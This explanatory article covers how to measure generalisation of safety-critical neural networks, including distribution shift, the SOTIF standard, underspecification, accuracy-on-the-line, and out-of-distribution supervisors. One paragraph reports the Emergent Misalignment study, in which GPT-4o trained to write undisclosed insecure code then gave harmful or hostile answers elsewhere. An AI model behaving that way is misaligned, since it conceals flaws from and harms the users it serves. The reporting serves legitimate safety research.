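# Measuring how safety-critical neural networks generalise beyond training loss and accuracy

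## What do training loss and accuracy measure, and what do they leave out?

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. In a network that recognises pedestrians, a training procedure sets the weights by working through labelled images, so no engineer writes down the rule for recognising a pedestrian. Developers then need to know how well the network generalises, meaning how well what it learned carries over to inputs outside its training data. They usually measure this with two numbers, the loss and the accuracy, which are good enough for many products. When a wrong output can injure or kill someone, engineers need information about the network that these two numbers don't provide.

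### Classifiers, loss and accuracy

Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Take one that sorts camera images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For every image its last layer produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(v_j) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_N))

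Here v_j is the raw score of class j and N is the number of classes. Scores of 2.2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian" give values of about 0.90 and 0.10. The class with the largest value is the prediction, and people commonly read that value as the network's confidence, in this case 90%. However, Lust and Condurache (2020) note in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks tend to be overconfident.

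Training loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class, averaged over the examples. An example adds nothing to the loss when that value is 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as the value approaches 0. The training procedure computes the loss on a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower it, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

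Accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. It is easier to understand than the loss but no use for adjusting the weights, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no predictions and so leaves the accuracy the same.

Two classifiers can have the same training accuracy but different training losses. Suppose classifiers A and B each label nine of ten images correctly, each time at 90% confidence, and both get the tenth wrong, A at 60% confidence and B at 99.9%.

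| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the nine right answers | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| Softmax value left for the correct class on the tenth image | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Loss on the tenth image | −ln 0.4 = 0.916 | −ln 0.001 = 6.908 |
| Average loss over ten images | 0.186 | 0.786 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B's loss is about four times A's, and nearly all of B's loss comes from one confident mistake. The loss therefore measures something that accuracy doesn't. The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. A classifier that got all ten images right with 55% confidence in each would have an accuracy of 100% but a loss of 0.598, three times A's.

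Two versions of classifier A could produce identical outputs on the original ten images but disagree on an eleventh, unlike the others, that shows a person lying in the road under a blanket. One could output "pedestrian" at 95% and the other "no pedestrian" at 95%. Both would still have a loss of 0.186 and an accuracy of 90%, because those figures are averages over the original ten images only. A real network that does well on a great many images will often do well on similar ones, but this has to be established by experiment because it does not follow from the loss and accuracy.

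### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally split their labelled data into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights and the validation data to make choices such as the size of the network or when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system.

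Data is split into training and test sets because a network can memorise its training examples. Henriksson (2023) points out in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that large networks can fit even random labels. A network that has done so may have a training loss close to zero without having learned anything that carries over to a new image. A network that performs well on the training data but poorly on the test data is overfitting, and the difference between the two results is the generalisation gap. For example, a network with 99% accuracy on the training data and 92% on the test data has a gap of seven percentage points.

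A network can have a small gap between training and test performance and still perform badly. A classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image will score about the same on both sets, even though it misses every pedestrian. Lust and Condurache suggest using the word "stability" when training performance predicts test performance, so that people don't confuse this property with correctness.

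### The assumption behind a test score

A test score is a useful forecast only if future inputs come from the same source as the test data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) sets this out formally. Developers want to minimise the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and labels, which is the average loss over everything the system could meet, weighted by how often it occurs. They don't know that distribution, so they use the average loss over a sample instead. With enough independent samples, the law of large numbers brings the two averages together. Ten samples are too few, since a model that gets nine of them right has a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy of about 55% to over 99%. Even a large sample doesn't help if future inputs come from a different source.

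An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. It might show an unknown kind of object, or weather that the cameras never recorded. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use.

A classifier's overall accuracy depends on how often each condition appears in the test data. Suppose a pedestrian classifier errs on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and 5% of the test images are foggy. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. If the same network, with unchanged weights, were used where half the images are foggy, its error rate would be 10.5%. If the test data had contained no fog, the measured error rate would have been 1% and would not have reflected the 20% error rate in fog.

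Averages hide failures on rare cases. If 10 of 10,000 test images show a wheelchair user at night and the network misses all ten, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer comparing two networks on accuracy alone would dismiss that difference as noise. Reporting a separate error rate for each group helps, but only if someone thought of the group beforehand and collected enough examples of it.

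Accuracy also weights all errors equally. A network that misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 images and one that reports 20 pedestrians who are not there both score 98%. Cross-entropy is more finely graded, but it doesn't reflect human harm any better, because it depends only on the correct class and the softmax value that class received. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that such a loss is an abstract measure of prediction error, whereas the harm a mistake does to people can depend on the situation. For example, failing to detect a pedestrian may be fatal if the person is five metres ahead but may have no consequences if they are on the far pavement.

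Developers do give some errors more weight than others, which answers part of the objection. But Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the possible outcomes for a machine moving through the world, let alone quantify how bad each would be.

Unfamiliar inputs are the harder problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that where there were no training examples, a network's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another. Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes. Henriksson notes that when an input belongs to none of them, the network still returns whichever listed class has the highest predicted probability.

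Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between a network's raw scores. Scores of −8.0 and −10.2 could mean that an image resembles neither class, yet they give the same 90% confidence as scores of 2.2 and 0. With two classes, the higher confidence is always at least 50%, whatever the image shows.

A network can be right on an OOD input and wrong on an in-distribution one. It may classify a strange vehicle correctly, by luck or by sound generalisation, and misclassify an ordinary image because it lies close to the boundary between two classes. Lust and Condurache use the term "generalization area" for the region in which a network's decisions are reasonably correct, on both old and new inputs. A test score estimates how often inputs from one source fall inside that region, but not where the region ends.

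### When the use is safety-critical

Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, explains that people usually call a system "safety-critical" if a failure could put lives at risk, cost a great deal of money or do widespread harm to the environment. The definition applies to any technology. Knight's examples include pacemakers, aircraft controls and nuclear plants, but also the emergency telephone service, whose prolonged loss would certainly lead to serious injury or death.

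Safety-critical systems need failure rates far below the error rates usually measured on test sets. Knight reports that the software for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. An image classifier with 95% accuracy misclassifies one image in 20, and a point or two of extra accuracy would still leave it far from that standard. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a car takes many images of the same pedestrian and may have other sensors, so one wrong output need not cause an accident.

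Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes, where the probabilities are known, and the epistemic uncertainty about those outcomes, which comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Minimising an average loss addresses the risk, at least roughly, but not the epistemic uncertainty.

The car industry has a standard based on a similar distinction. Its older standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. A network can run exactly as built and still mistake a road sign for a car, which is not a malfunction in this sense. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety agency, describes how the industry came to see that ISO 26262 did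 not cover this class of problem.

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance is insufficient. The standard identifies machine learning as a field where such causes are particularly relevant. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. False alarms can therefore be dangerous too, which is another reason to distrust a score that doesn't account for the scene. The 2022 edition is still the published one, though ISO began a working-draft study for its revision in July 2026.

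ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists by number. Many engineers say "safe" and "unsafe" where the standard uses "not hazardous" and "hazardous".

- **Area 1, known and safe:** a pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the developers have checked that the car brakes.
- **Area 2, known and unsafe:** low sun blinds the camera, and the developers are aware of it.
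- **Area 3, unknown and unsafe:** something that nobody has thought of or met in testing makes the car behave dangerously.
- **Area 4, unknown and safe:** something equally unforeseen happens, and the car copes.

Most of the work is moving scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering them, and from Area 2 to Area 1 by changing the system or restricting its use. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe their outcomes are. A single common hazard can therefore pose more risk than a thousand rare ones.

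*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives OOD inputs as an example of Area 3, but the two only partly overlap. Developers may know that their data contain no snow, which makes snow a known problem, and an unknown problem can arise on a familiar-looking street. A test set holds only what somebody has already collected and labelled, so a good score on it is weak evidence about Area 3.

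Test driving can turn up scenarios that no one put in a test set, and ISO 21448 calls for statistical testing to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. This testing also relies on the same-source assumption, because the test drives have to represent the traffic that the car will meet later. Since traffic and surroundings change, the standard also requires a plan for monitoring cars in the field. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are and how probable they are.

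Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, treat driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard. To guard against it, they propose a supervisor, a component that monitors the network at run time and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe to use. In their tests on image classifiers, changes in the weights that made little difference to loss or accuracy could greatly change how well a supervisor detected unfamiliar images. They therefore ask "what additional ways of measuring model generalization are needed" besides the loss and accuracy that developers use during training.

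## Can networks with the same accuracy behave differently in use?

Equally accurate networks can differ in how well a supervisor works on them, and they can also make very different numbers of mistakes once the inputs change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, blame many failures of deployed models on underspecification. A training pipeline consists of the training data, the type of model, the training procedure and the test on held-out data. They call it underspecified if it could return many trained models that do about equally well on held-out in-distribution data.

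Underspecification is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data. The pipeline does not distinguish the good ones from the bad ones, so arbitrary choices determine which one the developer gets. One such choice is the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used for a network's initial weights and other random steps in training.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.25 per day both when β = 0.35 and D = 10 and when β = 0.75 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts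 that about 36% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts about 6%. A deep network has millions of weights, so there is far more room for versions that fit the same data to make different predictions.

### Stress tests

More test data from the same source won't separate such predictors. D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests instead, which are evaluations built to probe one required behaviour that an ordinary test set does not check. They describe three kinds:

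- Stratified evaluations split a test set into groups and compare the results. For a classifier of skin conditions, the groups might be patients with different skin types.
- Shifted evaluations measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs with simulated snow or eye scans from a new type of camera.
- Contrastive evaluations change individual inputs in a way that should not matter and check whether the output changes. For example, replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence should not alter a judgement about someone's competence.

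Contrastive evaluations can catch problems that average accuracy doesn't show. If snow makes a network wrong on 50 images that it got right without it, and right on 50 that it got wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though 100 results changed.

### Two case studies

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet photographs with the highest level of artificial corruption, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

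| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which networks would do well on the corrupted images, since the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. The effect depends heavily on the type of change, though, and on ObjectNet accuracy varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images.

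Networks with similar accuracy also disagreed about many individual images. On average, two of these networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet images.

The problem persisted in a larger network, which another team had pretrained on a much bigger dataset. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. Average accuracy rose to 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on the images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

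D'Amour and colleagues also studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that combines how many cases a network catches with how many of its alarms are correct.

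The researchers suspected that the networks were relying on hospital routine as well as on patients' physical condition. Most patients have their kidney function tested in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may also have tests at other hours. To check, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the 15 scores spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times from those that changed in the other.

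The test is imperfect because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests carry some medical information. But a version trained without time stamps did just as well on ordinary test data, so the networks did not need the time of day to reach their scores.

### Shortcut features

The time of a blood test is an example of a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives an example in which most pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand. A network can then tell the animals apart by the ground alone. Such a network will score well on test pictures from the same source but may call any animal on grass a cow.

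Some shortcuts come from a defect in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that is otherwise missing from the image, so the most accurate network on that data has to use them, and retraining with another seed won't remove the shortcut. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network that ignores the shortcut can be just as accurate, but the training pipeline doesn't favour it.

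D'Amour and colleagues found this second situation in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. This correlation had little to do with a model's accuracy, so good performance did not require the stereotype.

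Newer language models can also generalise in unexpected ways from a narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Models can therefore learn the same code and behave differently elsewhere, although in this comparison the users' requests differed, not just the random seed.

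Developers can sometimes find the training examples that a network can't classify correctly by its shortcut. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) observes that the loss no longer separates these examples from the rest by the end of training. However, the network has fitted them one by one instead of by a shared rule, which makes its predictions on them easier to flip. Kumar therefore applies a fixed disturbance to every training input and records which predictions change.

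Kumar tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird can usually be guessed from the background. Giving the detected examples more influence in training, without using group labels, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

Expert knowledge can also narrow the choice of model. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict whether prostate cancer patients will be alive ten years after treatment. All else equal, a more advanced stage of cancer should never improve a patient's predicted chances. A neural network and a tree-based model trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers asked clinicians which rules of this kind should hold and built them into the tree-based model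 without loss of performance. This works only for requirements that someone can state in advance, and a requirement to recognise pedestrians by the right features is much harder to write down than a rule about cancer stages.

### Training networks to differ

Changing the random seed reveals only some of the predictors that a pipeline could return. To find more, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of networks to behave similarly on in-distribution data but differently outside it.

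Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and added a penalty to the usual loss so that the networks would respond to different features. The penalty uses the input gradient, which shows how much a network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Two networks whose input gradients point in the same direction are responding to the same features. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Networks could avoid this penalty by reacting to isolated pixels, so the researchers added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images.

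The first test of the method used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label in the training data, but only one was in each of the four test sets, a different one each time. Networks trained in the standard way used only the handwritten digit. They scored almost 100% when the digit predicted the label and about 50%, no better than guessing, when it did not. Among eight networks trained to differ and then fine-tuned, the best one for each test set scored 99.7% on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of networks trained directly on each test condition.

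The researchers also used Camelyon17, in which networks have to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained only the final layer of an already trained network. This alone produced networks whose accuracy varied widely at hospitals outside the training data, and in-distribution accuracy did not predict how well they did there. The network that did best at one outside hospital was typically not the best at another.

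Teney and colleagues conclude that a high score on outside data does not guarantee that a network is reliable, because it may have got that score by accident. A pedestrian detector might pass a test in fog by relying on a feature that disappears in snow. A small sample from the place where the network will be used is much more informative. When they set aside 1% of the images from the test hospital, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

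Teney and colleagues deliberately trained their networks to differ from one another, so these experiments show what a pipeline could return but not how often ordinary training would return it.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training often gives much more predictable results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern deep networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, so models that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted data.

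The line appears most clearly on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This scale turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small photographs.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
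| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line relating accuracy on the ordinary test to accuracy on the shifted data. Where that line holds, a developer can choose the best network for the shifted data by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the ordinary test.

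Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect this. Suppose that each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the classes with a flat boundary,

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

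The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as d grows. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. Ordinary accuracy still ranks the two models correctly, but their error rates don't stay low. The better model's error rate rises from 1% to more than 5%.

The theory also suggests when the line should break. The direction of the shift must be independent of the models, so inputs designed to fool a particular network can break the pattern. Pretraining on other data can also break it if those data contain information about the shift. In practice, pretraining changed the line for the wildlife photographs but not for the satellite images. The spread of the data must also keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by replacing the random noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that varied in the same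 pattern as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The line is compatible with the differences between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely differing accuracies, and a gap of a few points hardly disturbs a trend over such a range. The 50 ImageNet networks in D'Amour and colleagues' study had almost the same ordinary accuracy, so a line would predict almost no difference between them, and the differences they did show came from something else. A developer choosing between several good candidates is usually also comparing networks with similar accuracy.

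### Where the line fails

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

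Errors in the training labels can even reverse the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on satellite images and on digits whose colour was weakly linked to the label. Models that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution when few labels were wrong, but less accurate out-of-distribution when many labels were wrong and the data contained a shortcut. On the satellite images, the relationship stayed positive if training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

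Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on outside data overall but worse on some subsets of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which outside examples each one got right. They then searched for such subsets. The table shows the largest ones where the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower.

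| Dataset | Outside examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one outside hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images from the outside hospital system and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000.

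A long enough search could turn up a subset that shows the opposite trend, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and tested them on another. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, while the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the reversed X-ray subset than in the full set.

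A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Suppose one network has higher ordinary accuracy than another. On 100 outside X-rays, it gets one fewer right among the 77 in the reversed subset but eight more right among the other 23, so it gets seven more right overall. The finding is therefore compatible with large average gains from more accurate networks, but those networks may do worse for particular patients.

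Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks for performance on shifted data are unsuitable for testing whether networks rely on shortcuts. Under the conditions they derive, a suitable benchmark should not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data, but most existing ones do. If they are right, such a correlation may mean only that the benchmark's shortcuts still work on the shifted data. Their argument concerns what a benchmark can detect and does not settle how often harmful shifts happen in use.

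A developer can check for a line directly, but only with labelled data from the new conditions. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line for shifts similar to those that have already shown one. Other researchers try to predict a network's accuracy on shifted data without any labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets whose groups involved strong shortcuts. The five methods it tested on a different dataset, divided into groups without strong shortcuts, did not fail in this way.

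## How does a supervisor work, and how is it scored?

When developers can't predict how a network will perform on unfamiliar inputs, they can add a supervisor to try to stop the system from acting on the network's outputs for those inputs. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) describes how a supervisor could work in a self-driving car and proposes a common way to test different designs.

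### From input to fallback

A supervised system handles each input in four steps:

1. The network computes its output as usual, for example "no pedestrian".
2. The supervisor computes an anomaly score, a single number that rates how unfamiliar the input is.
3. The system compares this score with a threshold that the developers chose beforehand.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the system uses the network's output. Otherwise it discards the output and switches to a simpler fallback.

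Henriksson and colleagues call the fallback a "safe track". They want it to contain no machine learning, so that engineers can certify it by conventional methods. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) gives two examples of fallbacks, a car stopping at the side of the road and a photo service passing an image to a person.

The threshold determines how readily the supervisor rejects inputs. Weiss and Tonella argue that developers should not tune it on known outliers (OOD inputs), because these may not resemble those the system will encounter. Instead, developers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1%, and set the threshold so that the supervisor rejects 1% of the validation inputs that the network classifies correctly. This controls the false-alarm rate only when conditions in use are similar to those in the validation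 data, and it does not determine how many outliers the supervisor will catch.

### Five anomaly scores

The simplest anomaly score uses the softmax values p_j that the network already computes:

A(x) = 1 − max_j p_j

A network that is 90% confident in its prediction gives an anomaly score of 0.10. In two later papers, Henriksson and colleagues print "argmax" where they mean "max". Argmax would return the predicted class instead of its softmax value.

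*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline for other methods to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Softmax confidence can therefore help rank inputs by familiarity even when the percentages are misleading.

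ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to the baseline. It divides the raw scores v_j by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

S_j(x; T) = exp(v_j / T) / (exp(v_1 / T) + … + exp(v_N / T))

An ordinary softmax has T = 1, while ODIN often uses T = 1,000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that when T is large, the result behaves almost like the raw scores, so it depends mainly on how much larger the top score is than the rest.

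For example, suppose a familiar image has raw scores of 10, 6 and 0, and an outlier has 5, 0 and 0. At T = 1, their highest softmax values are 0.982 and 0.987, so the outlier looks more familiar. At T = 1,000, they are 0.33489 and 0.33445, so the familiar image now has the higher value. The difference is tiny, but a threshold can separate the two.

ODIN also alters the image slightly before computing the final score:

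x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log max_j S_j(x; T))

The gradient ∇ shows how to change each pixel value to raise the highest softmax value, and ε is the size of the change. The change usually raises that value more for familiar images than for outliers. The anomaly score is 1 − max_j S_j(x̃; T).

Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which developers could not do for outliers they have never seen. They report that it did not seem to matter which outliers they used for tuning. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) needs no outliers to choose ε.

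OpenMax compares the network's whole pattern of raw scores with the patterns the network produced in training. Bendale and Boult (2015) observe in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, while an artificial image built to fool the network may score high for "hammerhead" without raising the others.

OpenMax first averages the raw scores of the correctly classified training images in each class. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those images and their class average. For a new input, this gives each of the top few classes a weight ω_j between 0 and 1, which is lower the more unusual the input's distance from that class is. All other classes keep a weight of 1. OpenMax uses the weights to move part of each score to an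 extra class, "unknown":

v̂_j = ω_j v_j  and  v̂_unknown = Σ_j (1 − ω_j) v_j

If the raw scores are 10, 6 and 0 and the weights are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, the revised scores are 3, 4.8 and 0, and "unknown" gets the remaining 8.2. Softmax then gives "unknown" 96%, whereas the original network gave the first class 98%. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger et al., 2019) uses 1 minus the highest revised softmax value as the anomaly score, and also rejects an input if "unknown" is the most likely class. Bendale and Boult warn that OpenMax can miss an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark.

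Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance one layer earlier, in the list of numbers from which the network computes its raw scores. These numbers are called features, and f(x) stands for the features of input x. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

A(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

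Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary around their class averages. Dividing by this variation makes the same deviation count for more in a feature that usually varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

Lee and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by altering the image slightly, as ODIN does, and by combining distances from several layers. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with photographs of house numbers as outliers, setting each threshold to let through 95% of familiar images. The softmax baseline caught 32.5% of the outliers, ODIN 86.6%, and the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5%. The improved version caught 96.4%, so the two additions accounted for most of its advantage over the baseline.

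An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. If the developers train it only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less well. With x̂ as the rebuilt image, a simple anomaly score is the squared reconstruction error:

A(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Henriksson and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a probability distribution over codes z. Their anomaly score is the negative of a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood:

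A(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the image cannot be reconstructed well from the codes. The second measures how far the image's distribution over codes, q, is from the standard distribution, p. This supervisor needs only the camera image, but it has no information about how the main network will respond to that image.

### The 2019 evaluation framework

Researchers had often tested supervisors on different data and with different metrics, which made the results hard to compare. Henriksson and colleagues propose four pairs of datasets or driving collections, arranged into six test cases:

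| Familiar images | Outliers | Test images: familiar / outlier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters from over 50 alphabets | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| Simulated motorway in sunshine | The same motorway in fog | 788 / 787 |
| Simulated motorway in sunshine | Simulated city streets | 788 / 488 |
| Real driving by day, without rain | Driving at night | 127,500 / 75,000 |
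| Real driving by day, without rain | Driving in rain | 127,500 / 60,000 |

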